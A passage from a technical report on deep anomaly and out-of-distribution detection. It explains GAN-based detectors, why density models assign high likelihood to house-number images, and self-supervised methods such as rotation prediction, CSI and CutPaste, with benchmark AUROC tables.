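$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

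so D gets better at telling real images from generated ones while G gets better at fooling it.

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, built the first GAN-based anomaly detector, AnoGAN, for scans of the retina. They trained a GAN on a million small patches, each 64 by 64 pixels, from 270 scans of healthy subjects. The trained generator turns a code into a healthy-looking patch, but a GAN has no part that works in the other direction, from a patch to its code. AnoGAN therefore has to search for the code:

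1. It picks a random code and generates a patch from it.
2. It measures how much the generated patch differs from the patch under examination, x.
3. It calculates how the difference would change with each number in the code, and adjusts the code slightly to reduce it. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
4. It repeats this for a set number of steps and keeps the last code.

The difference in step 2 has two parts. The residual loss compares pixels, and the discrimination loss compares the outputs f of a middle layer of the discriminator, which here serves as a feature extractor:

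$$L_R = \sum |x - G(z)|, \qquad L_D = \sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|$$

The anomaly score is the weighted sum of the two losses after the last step, (1 − λ)L_R + λL_D. The pixel differences also show where in the patch the anomaly lies. On scans from ten further healthy subjects and ten patients, AnoGAN identified patches containing retinal fluid, as well as small bright spots that no expert had labelled.

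AnoGAN's score is still a reconstruction error, so it depends on the generator being unable to produce anomalies. The generator was never trained to copy an input, which removes one way of learning the identity shortcut. But the search can end at a poor latent code, which gives a healthy patch a high score.

### Encoders instead of searches

The search is also slow. Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, replaced it with an encoder E trained together with the generator G and the discriminator, a design called a bidirectional GAN or BiGAN. The discriminator receives either a real image paired with the encoder's code for it, (x, E(x)), or a generated image paired with the code that produced it, (G(z), z). E has to learn to reverse G to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. A new input then needs only one pass through each network, and G(E(x))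 replaces the image that AnoGAN would have searched for.

On MNIST, with the discriminator's features in the score, this cut the time per batch to about 9 milliseconds, from 7.3 seconds for AnoGAN with 500 search steps. The gain in accuracy is less clear. On KDD99, a dataset of network connections, the best BiGAN variant had an F1 score of 0.937, compared with 0.887 for AnoGAN, but an earlier detector without a GAN also reached 0.937. F1 combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of anomalies caught. The comparison is also odd because attacks outnumber ordinary traffic in this dataset, so Zenati and colleagues trained on the attacks and treated the ordinary traffic as anomalous.

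In their results, comparing the discriminator's features worked better on MNIST, while using its real-or-fake output worked better on KDD99. Someone with only normal data could not have known which to choose.

GANomaly compares codes instead of images. Its generator encodes the input x as z and decodes z into a copy x̂, which a second encoder turns into another code, ẑ. Pang and colleagues list three training losses: a contextual loss for the difference between x and x̂, an encoding loss for the difference between z and ẑ, and a feature-matching loss from the discriminator. The anomaly score is the distance between the two codes. If the decoder turns a damaged screw into a sound one, the codes should differ, while small pixel differences that don't matter should have little effect on the score.

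GANomaly still misses any anomaly that the network copies perfectly. If the second encoder works like the first, a perfect copy has the same code as the original, so the distance between the two codes is zero.

*A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* covered the field in 2019, and researchers kept extending these designs for some years. *Dual-encoder Bidirectional Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (2020) changed the encoder, and *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs* (2022) added some known anomalies to the training. GANs have since become less prominent, at least in OOD detection. The eleven earlier image detectors listed in a comparison in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* by Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) are mostly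 based on likelihood or diffusion, and none is a GAN.

### House numbers that outrank the training photographs

A density model makes it possible to apply the definition of an anomaly from the start of this report almost literally: compute p(x) and flag the input if the result is low. One kind of density model, the normalizing flow, is an invertible network f that turns an image into a code of the same size. The engineer chooses a simple distribution p_Z for the codes, usually a standard Gaussian, and the density of an image follows from

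$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training raises the average log p(x) over the normal data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the rule with a flow called Glow. They trained it on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of the SVHN house numbers. They reported results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit is a doubling of likelihood.

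A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihood to house numbers. A VAE and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, showed the same effect. Neither stopping training early nor averaging the likelihoods of five models helped. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect is not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

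Newer models have the same problem. In Barkley and colleagues' table, the likelihood from a diffusion model has an AUROC of 0.091 for detecting SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. This means that when an SVHN house number is paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the model rates the house number as more likely about 91% of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.909, but it would also lower the same method's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs among celebrity faces from 0.814 to 0.186. A user without examples of OOD data cannot know when to reverse the score.

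### Simple images and the variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by comparing the spread of the two datasets. If the datasets have about the same mean x₀, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,\big(\Sigma_{\text{OOD}} - \Sigma_{\text{normal}}\big)\Big\}$$

where the Σ are the covariance matrices, which record how widely the data vary. Near a peak of the density the curvature ∇² log p is negative. If the OOD data vary less than the normal data, the expression is a product of two negatives, and the OOD data get the higher likelihood.

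A model that fits the normal data exactly can still assign higher likelihood to OOD data. Suppose the normal data are one-dimensional with mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Its log density at x is a constant minus x²/8. The subtracted term averages 0.5 for the normal data but only 0.125 for OOD data with mean 0 and variance 1. The OOD data therefore have a higher average log density, because they lie closer to the peak.

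SVHN and CIFAR-10 fit this description, because their pixel means are similar and SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues also confirmed that shifting an image's pixels towards mid-grey raises its likelihood, as the explanation predicts. The sign of their formula does not depend on the trained weights for flows whose volume term is the same for every input, but for other models the argument is only an approximation around one point. The argument accounts for the direction of the effect, but the spread of pixel values describes an image only crudely. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that the models capture low-level statistics instead of what the pictures show.

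### Typical sets

Samples from a distribution can be extremely unlikely to fall near its point of highest density. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so the distance is almost always within one or two of √3072, or about 55.4. The density at that distance is lower than at the centre by a factor of about e¹⁵³⁶. Samples still fall there because the volume at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, so there is very little volume near the centre.

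The region where draws do land is the typical set. More precisely, it contains the points whose negative log density is close to its average value, the entropy H:

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon$$

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that, for a model trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers are like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian: they have high density but lie outside the typical set. This would explain why the model never generates images that look like house numbers. The paper's test flags a batch of inputs when its average log-likelihood is unusually low or high compared with the training data, using a threshold set on held-out normal data.

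With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Batches help only if all their members come from the same source, so they would not help detect one cracked screw among nine sound ones. For individual images, Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.870 for this test on the same datasets.

The test fails when OOD inputs have likelihoods similar to those of normal inputs. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces assigned CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of likelihoods as unseen faces, so no threshold could separate them. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the test flagged only about a fifth of batches, even with 150 images in each.

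*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out a deeper difficulty, which is that whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. The centre of the Gaussian is highly atypical by its distance from the centre, but the average of its coordinates is 0, the expected value for a random draw. The point (1, 1, …, 1) lies at a typical distance from the centre, √3072, but the average of its coordinates is 1, about 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

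### Dense regions with almost no mass

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) attribute the high likelihoods to very thin regions. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region with very high density can still hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

Their example is a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussian clouds. The cloud for the normal data is a flat sheet, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The other cloud, far away, is a rod, long in one direction and thin in the other two. Let the long and wide directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the thin ones 0.0001, and let the rod hold one thousandth of the total probability. Each cloud's peak density is proportional to its probability divided by the product of its three standard deviations, which is about 10,000 for the sheet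 and 100,000 for the rod. The density at the middle of the rod is therefore ten times the highest density on the sheet, although only about one in a thousand samples from the model comes from the rod.

Kamkari and colleagues measure thinness by local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's data extend around a point. This dimension is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the rod. They argue that images of house numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs, so the house numbers can lie on something like the rod. This also explains why the effect is one-sided. If the OOD data had more dimensions than the normal data, a high density over them would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate such images, which it does not.

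The geometry shows that a well-trained model can have a dense, thin region somewhere, but not why that region should lie exactly where the house numbers are. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that this could look like an unbelievable coincidence. They point to earlier findings that flows respond mainly to fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which photographs and house numbers share. They suggest that other generative models behave similarly.

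### Density depends on the coordinates

All of these explanations treat density as a fixed property of an input. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it also depends on how someone chose to record the data. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of the same object in the new coordinates is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

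For example, suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that small values are rare. Recording x² or x³ instead loses no information, since either can be turned back into x. But it changes which values look unusual:

| Quantity recorded | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

A detector that scores inputs by the density of x flags small values first. If it uses the density of x² instead, all values get the same score, and if it uses the density of x³, it flags large values first. The density is exact in all three cases, so a better model would not help.

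Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates in which the density of every point equals s(x). This change only has to stretch one coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x). In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution of the data the same. Typicality tests fail too because they also use the density, and in coordinates where the data are uniform, every point is equally typical.

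They also construct an example with ordinary pixel values. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are close to black. These dark pixels are spread over a colour range a thousand times larger, so white and black have the same density. The detector flags only a particular dark grey and accepts the white pixels, which a person would notice first.

The theorem does not predict how often the problem occurs, because nobody designs image formats to mislead a detector. But pixel values depend on the camera's sensor, its colour processing and any resizing, none of which engineers chose with anomaly detection in mind.

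The strength of the argument also depends on whether normal and OOD data can overlap. Le Lan and Dinh assume that every possible image has positive density. Kamkari and colleagues assume that photographs and house numbers do not overlap. If so, the true density of photographs is zero at every image of a house number and stays zero under a smooth change of coordinates, so a perfect model would detect every house number. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels makes the two distributions overlap.

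Li and colleagues show that accuracy and detection can conflict even when the coordinates stay fixed. In their example, the normal data come from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data come from N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), and it scores each point by its distance from μ, flagging those with high scores. With μ = 0 the model matches the normal data exactly, but it flags large negative values as readily as large positive ones, and its AUROC is 0.855. With μ = −2 the model fits the normal data badly, but almost all larger values get higher scores, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. The AUROC approaches its maximum as μ goes to minus infinity.

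If the OOD data came from N(−2, 1) instead, the model with μ = −2 would have an AUROC of only 0.145. The best detector depends on where the OOD data lie, and the normal data contain no information about that. A user wants to know whether x is more likely to come from another source. This depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in trained networks. They trained flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. As the flows improved at modelling faces, their AUROC rose at first but eventually fell.

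### Correcting the likelihood

A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. A likelihood-ratio detector therefore trains a second model on distorted versions of the normal data and compares the two likelihoods. The method relies on both models capturing the background equally well, so that the ratio keeps only what is specific to the normal data. Le Lan and Dinh note that the second model amounts to a guess about how anomalies are distributed.

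Another method uses a compression program to correct the likelihood for image complexity, since simple images compress well. Kamkari and colleagues instead combine the likelihood with local intrinsic dimension, flagging an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the latent code noticeably changes the image.

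The table gives AUROC from their comparison. The last row shows the normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues, which learns to give high error to images it would otherwise wrongly accept.

| Method | Normal CIFAR-10, OOD SVHN | Normal SVHN, OOD CIFAR-10 | Normal CIFAR-10, OOD CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 0.063 | 0.987 | 0.391 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.396 |
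| Flow: complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.771 | 0.479 |
| Flow: likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.987 | 0.655 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 0.064 | 0.996 | 0.360 |
| Diffusion: likelihood ratio | 0.829 | 0.326 | 0.553 |
| Diffusion: likelihood and dimension | 0.944 | 0.996 | 0.648 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.887 |

Papers often leave out the case in the middle column, where the normal data are the simpler set. Plain likelihood works in this case, and both the complexity correction and the likelihood ratios make detection worse. These two methods seem to suit the well-known failure better than the general problem. Adding the dimension avoids this drawback, which is good evidence for the geometric explanation, though its results on faces are weak.

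The AUROC figures for the combined method are somewhat optimistic. The method uses two thresholds, and Kamkari and colleagues compute AUROC from the best pair at each false positive rate. Finding that pair requires OOD examples, which a user would not have.

### Scores from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, random noise gradually drowns out each image, and a network learns to reverse the process. In doing so it learns the score, s(x) = ∇ log p(x), at each noise level. The score is the direction in which the density rises fastest, and its length shows how steeply the density rises. (This is the usual statistical term and has nothing to do with an anomaly score.)

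Detectors use several parts of this process. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it and measures how much the result differs from the original. LMD hides part of the image and uses the model to fill it in. MSMA records the length of the score at several noise levels. DiffPath applies a single pretrained diffusion model to many tasks.

SCOPED, a method that Barkley and colleagues published in 2025, compares the length of the score with the curvature of the log density:

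$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,(\nabla_x s(x))}$$

For the Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the score at x is −x, so T(x) is the squared distance from the centre divided by 3,072. This is close to 1 for almost every draw and 0 at the centre. T therefore clearly distinguishes the centre from typical draws, whereas a likelihood detector would rate the centre as the most normal point because it has the highest density.

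Barkley and colleagues compare these methods in the table below, which gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. They took most of the figures from earlier work. DoSE is a density-based method that uses several summary statistics together. The last column gives the number of network passes each diffusion method needs per image, including the derivative calculations for SCOPED.

| Method | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Passes |
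|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.520 | – |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 | – |
| DoSE | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.571 | – |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.390 | 0.659 | 0.536 | 350 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.557 | 0.604 | 10,000 |
| MSMA | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.615 | 10 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 10 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 | 4 |

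Several methods now detect house numbers well, so the original failure no longer rules out generative models. But a method that works on one dataset may fail on another. LMD is almost perfect on house numbers and close to guessing on faces. Results also depend on the implementation. DDPM-OOD has an AUROC of 0.390 on house numbers here, while Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.876 for their version of the same approach, which compared the images using a separate pretrained network.

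None of the methods in the table does much better than chance on CIFAR-100, whose photographs differ from those of CIFAR-10 only in the classes they show. Most of the scores in the table depend on an image's pixels and textures, which are nearly the same in the two datasets. An energy-based model, which learns a density that need not sum to one, does better, scoring 0.830 on CIFAR-100 and 0.910 on house numbers.

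Larger diffusion models can also fail to detect images that look quite unlike their training data. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, using its error in removing noise as the anomaly score. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on close-up images of textures. The model often restored the noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them, much as an autoencoder can rebuild an unfamiliar figure from familiar strokes.

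Li and colleagues argue that a detector should model only the properties that matter to the user. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures the breeds accurately assigns any dog a far lower probability than any cat. A user who wants to find other animals needs a model that captures only whether an animal is a dog or a cat. The features of a pretrained network may separate such properties better than pixels do. When Barkley and colleagues fitted a small diffusion model to these features instead of pixels, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose to 0.969.

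## Self-supervised tasks: predicting what comes next, naming a transformation, matching views

In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data itself. For example, a network might learn to predict the next frame of a video or to recognise how an image has been rotated. Each task teaches the network particular regularities, and a detector built on that task mostly detects anomalies that break them.

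### Predicting the next frame

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, applied prediction to surveillance video. Their network receives four consecutive frames and outputs a forecast Î of the fifth frame, I. The basic training signal is the squared difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\hat{I}_{t+1} - I_{t+1}\big\|^2, \qquad \hat{I}_{t+1} = f(I_{t-3}, I_{t-2}, I_{t-1}, I_t)$$

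Three more loss terms improve the forecast. One compares edges to keep the picture sharp, another comes from a discriminator, as in a GAN, and the third compares motion. For the motion term, a separate frozen network estimates the optical flow, which is the speed and direction of movement in each part of the picture, for both the real next frame and the forecast, and the loss penalises the difference. Liu and colleagues added this term because a forecast can have nearly the right pixels and still imply the wrong movement. On two datasets of pedestrian walkways, the motion term raised AUROC from 0.818 to 0.831 and from 0.935 to 0.954.

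The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the forecast, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{(\max \hat{I})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

A forecast with ten times the error scores 10 decibels lower, and a low score suggests an anomaly. The method assumes that normal events are easier to predict than abnormal ones. Pang and colleagues explain that to forecast accurately, a network must learn how each element of a sequence depends on the ones before it, and anomalies often violate those dependencies. The same reasoning applies to sensor readings or any other sequence.

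The full method beat a convolutional autoencoder on all four video datasets. The narrowest win was 0.849 against 0.800, and the widest was 0.728 against 0.609, on a dataset with thirteen scenes. Liu and colleagues rescale the PSNR within each test video, so that the worst forecast gets 0 and the best gets 1. A live detector can't do this, because the worst forecast can't be identified until the video ends. Rescaling also gives at least one frame the lowest possible score, even in an uneventful video.

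Some normal events are hard to predict, such as which way a pedestrian will turn at a crossroads. In Liu and colleagues' small artificial dataset, the PSNR dips briefly in this case and recovers once the pedestrian chooses a direction, whereas a truck that drives into the scene keeps the PSNR low. Averaging the score over time would therefore reduce such false alarms, though it would also hide very brief anomalies.

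Anomalies that are easy to predict are a more serious problem. At 25 frames a second, a bicycle moving at 5 metres a second covers only 20 centimetres between frames, so even a copy of the last frame would be a fairly good forecast. In sample clips from *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023), the errors for anomalies hardly stand out in the next frame but become clearer in later ones. According to the paper, a network shown several past frames may also continue an unusual motion as readily as a normal one. Its method forecasts a sequence from a single frame, which contains no motion to continue, so the network has to fill in the motion it learned from normal video. This presumably makes forecasts of normal events less certain, since a single frame often doesn't show which way a pedestrian is walking.

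### Naming the transformation

Still images have no next frame, so the engineer has to create another task. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) make 72 copies of every normal image by combining flips, shifts and rotations. They train a classifier with the ordinary cross-entropy loss to identify the transformation that produced each copy. To score a new image, they transform it in all 72 ways and check how well the classifier identifies the transformations.

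Suppose the normal data are photographs of horses, and the classifier chooses among four rotations. The table gives invented values for the probability it assigns to the correct one.

| Rotation of the copy | Horse | Truck | Plain ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 90° | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 180° | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 270° | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
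| Anomaly score (1 − average) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The classifier has learned where a horse's head and legs belong, which is little help with a truck, so the truck gets a higher anomaly score.

This average is the simpler of the two scores that Golan and El-Yaniv describe. Their main score also accounts for the classifier's usual mistakes. For each transformation, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, to the classifier's outputs on normal images. A new image scores as normal if its outputs are typical under these distributions. They call the simple average only slightly worse, but Bergman and Hoshen (2020) found larger gaps in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*. On CIFAR-10, the simple average reached 0.816 and the Dirichlet score 0.860. On pictures of clothing, the results were 0.798 and 0.935.

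Golan and El-Yaniv tested detectors on CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Their method reached an average AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD, the best earlier detector in their comparison. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, their method averaged 0.888, and none of the others averaged above 0.525. Reconstruction methods still score lower on the CIFAR-10 test. The improved autoencoder that Yamaç and colleagues published in 2026 averaged 0.717.

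The method did less well when the normal class was diverse. With groups of CIFAR-100 classes as normal data, the average score fell to 0.787, and the score for invertebrates other than insects was only 0.580.

Golan and El-Yaniv also checked that the classifier had learned something about the normal class itself. They trained a classifier on images of the digit 3, then gradually altered images of the digit 0 to make them score as more normal. The zeros began to look like threes, while threes put through the same process barely changed.

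### Why symmetry defeats the task

The ball in the table looks the same after every rotation, so the classifier must give all four copies the same set of probabilities. Those four probabilities sum to 1, and each is the correct one for one copy, so the average probability given to the correct rotation is 0.25, however good the classifier is. This helps detect a ball when the normal data are horses. If the normal data are balls, though, every normal image gets an anomaly score of 0.75, and training on them teaches the classifier nothing that would make other images score higher.

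Golan and El-Yaniv demonstrate this with handwritten digits. With 8 as the normal digit, 3 as the anomaly and a left-right flip as the only transformation, the AUROC is 0.646, because a flipped 8 looks much the same as the original. With 3 as the normal digit and 8 as the anomaly, it is 0.957. With 8 as the normal digit again and a seven-pixel shift instead of the flip, it is 0.919. Symmetrical objects are therefore difficult only when the transformation doesn't visibly change them.

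A dataset can be symmetrical even when the objects in it are not. A screw has a head at one end and a point at the other, but the screws in the MVTec photographs lie at many different angles. Rotating one of these photographs makes it look like another training photograph, so the classifier can't tell whether it was rotated. In general, if a transformation leaves the distribution of normal images unchanged, no classifier can do better than guess whether an image was transformed.

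### Matching views

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise two altered versions of the same image. The alterations, such as crops and colour changes, produce "views" of the image, and the encoder has to give views of the same image similar features and views of different images dissimilar ones. For a view with features z, a partner z⁺ from the same image and a set of other views, the loss is

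$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{z^-} \exp(\text{sim}(z, z^-)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors and τ is a constant that sets the scale.

*CSI* (contrasting shifted instances; Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) adds rotated copies of each image to the views that the encoder must push away. With τ = 0.5, a partner with similarity 0.9 and two other images with similarity 0.1, the loss is about 0.34. Adding a rotated copy with similarity 0.8 to the other images raises the loss to 0.80, and the encoder can reduce it by learning to distinguish upright images from rotated ones. CSI also trains a classifier to name the rotation, as Golan and El-Yaniv do.

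CSI's basic score is the similarity between a new image and the closest training image, multiplied by the length of the new image's feature vector:

$$s(x) = \max_m \, \text{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \|z(x)\|$$

A high value means the image is likely normal. The length is useful because training tends to make the vectors of normal images longer. The full score repeats this calculation for all four rotations, comparing each rotated copy with training images turned the same way. It also adds the classifier's support for the correct rotation.

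Detection depends heavily on how the encoder treats rotated copies. On the one-class CIFAR-10 test, ordinary contrastive learning has an average AUROC of 0.879. Training the encoder to match rotated copies to the original lowers this to 0.765, because the encoder then ignores orientation, which would have helped it spot unfamiliar objects. Training it to push the copies away from the original instead raises the AUROC to 0.916, and adding the rotation classifier raises it to 0.943.

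CSI detected anomalies better than ordinary contrastive learning, although its features were no better for classifying images. Tack and colleagues trained a network with each method on all of CIFAR-10, without labels, and then fitted a simple classifier to the features. Its accuracy was 90.5% with ordinary contrastive learning and 90.2% with CSI.

An engineer can choose which transformation CSI should push away without seeing any anomalies. Tack and colleagues measured how easily an ordinary contrastive model distinguishes transformed copies from untouched images. Of the six transformations they tried, rotation was the easiest to detect, followed by shuffling the parts of an image, and these two also gave the largest improvements when CSI pushed them away. The best choice depends on the data. When the normal images were textures and the anomalies were photographs of textiles, rotation hardly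 changed the images and made detection worse, while random noise improved it. This is the same problem as with the screws, but here the engineer could discover it beforehand from the normal data alone.

CSI also works when the normal data contain several unlabelled classes. Trained on all of CIFAR-10, it detects images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.892. The likelihood of a Glow model reached only 0.582 on CIFAR-100. The diffusion model that Barkley and colleagues fitted in 2026 reached 0.969 on CIFAR-100, but it used features from a network pretrained on other images, whereas CSI is trained from scratch.

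Tack and colleagues also found that a resizing error in two popular OOD test sets had left artefacts that made the images easy to detect. After the sets were repaired, CSI's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.903 on one and from 0.976 to 0.933 on the other. The AUROC of a detector that relied on rotation alone fell further.

### Pasted patches and real defects

All these image tests use unfamiliar kinds of object as anomalies. In a factory, the anomaly is usually a familiar object with something wrong in one small place. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, designed a task for this case:

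1. Cut a small rectangle out of a normal photograph.
2. Optionally rotate the piece or change its colours.
3. Paste it back at a random position in the photograph.
4. Train a network to tell the altered photographs from the untouched ones.

A three-way version adds long, thin patches as a separate class. After training, Li, Sohn and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the features of the normal photographs and score each image by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre, rather than by the network's answer to the task. Images far from the centre are flagged. They score the features from rotation training in the same way, so the comparison below between rotation and CutPaste is between their features.

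The table gives average AUROC for each training task on unfamiliar objects and on defects. Cutout, a simpler relative of CutPaste, covers a rectangle with a single colour. The CSI figure for defects comes from *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2021).

| Training task | One CIFAR-10 class against the other nine | MVTec defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.913 | 0.731 |
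| CSI | 0.943 | 0.636 |
| Cutout | 0.602 | 0.713 |
| CutPaste | 0.694 | 0.909 |
| Three-way CutPaste | – | 0.952 |

The ranking almost reverses from one column to the other. A network can predict how a bottle has been rotated without detecting cracks, so rotation training does little to make it represent them. CutPaste trains the network to detect breaks in a surface or pattern. An intact dog has no such breaks, so this training does little to help the network detect a dog as an anomaly when all the normal images show cats.

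Part of rotation's poor average comes from objects without a fixed orientation. On screws, rotation features have an AUROC of 0.358, which is worse than guessing. On toothbrushes, which always point the same way, they reach 0.991. Capsules are aligned too, but rotation features reach only 0.718 on them. Li, Sohn and colleagues suspect that rotation teaches a network about whole objects but not about continuity or repetition.

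CutPaste does not seem to succeed only because its patches look like defects. When Li, Sohn and colleagues plotted the features of the patched images and the real defects, the two groups barely overlapped, yet the real defects were still separate from the normal photographs. The network also detected artificial defects in shapes and colours it had not trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.983, though this test was fairly mild because those defects were also foreign patches on an otherwise undamaged object.

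The difficulty of the task also matters. A grey rectangle is easy to find with a crude filter, and training on it gives an AUROC of 0.713. Random colours raise this to 0.761. A patch from the same photograph has the right colours and texture, so the network has to compare the patch with its surroundings, and the AUROC rises to 0.909.

CutPaste needs no real defects for training, but it assumes that defects will be small local irregularities. This assumption suits the MVTec photographs but fits CIFAR-10 poorly. To choose between rotation and CutPaste, someone with only normal images would have to know which kind of anomaly to expect.

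### When a better network gives a worse score

Pretraining on ImageNet usually improves the features, but it can worsen the results of detectors that rely on rotation. For CSI, one such detector, Reiss and Hoshen report an average AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.943 when training starts from random weights and 0.895 when it starts from ImageNet weights.

Their explanation is that a pretrained network has already learned what many objects look like, so it can recognise the rotation of an anomaly too. In the earlier example, the average probability of the correct rotation might rise from 0.95 to 0.99 for horses and from 0.45 to 0.90 for trucks. The network now predicts rotation better for both, but the gap the detector depends on has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.09. A smaller gap lowers the AUROC only if the scores vary enough from image to image that the two groups start to overlap.

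The drop from 0.943 to 0.895 could come from rotation, the contrastive loss, or both, because CSI uses both and Reiss and Hoshen show that contrastive training alone damages pretrained features. A pretrained network places images of one class in a small region of the feature space. The contrastive loss pushes different normal images apart, so training spreads them over the whole space. Anomalies are then less likely to land in an empty region, and the network loses some of the useful structure it started with.

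Reiss and Hoshen's remedy, the mean-shifted contrastive loss, measures the angles between features from the centre of the normal data instead of from the origin. From this centre, the features of normal images already point in many directions, so the loss no longer has to spread them out. With a large ImageNet network, the method achieves an average AUROC of 0.972 on CIFAR-10.

The pretrained network already contained the information needed to detect the anomalies. Reiss and Hoshen left an ImageNet network unchanged and scored each image by its distance to the nearest normal images in feature space. The AUROC was 0.925, or 0.958 when they compared only the directions of the feature vectors. Later self-supervised encoders such as DINO do better. Good features need a score that uses them, and success at the training task is a useful score only when the network fails at the task on anomalies.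 Likewise, an autoencoder's reconstruction error is useful only when the autoencoder reconstructs anomalies poorly.

### Data without natural transformations

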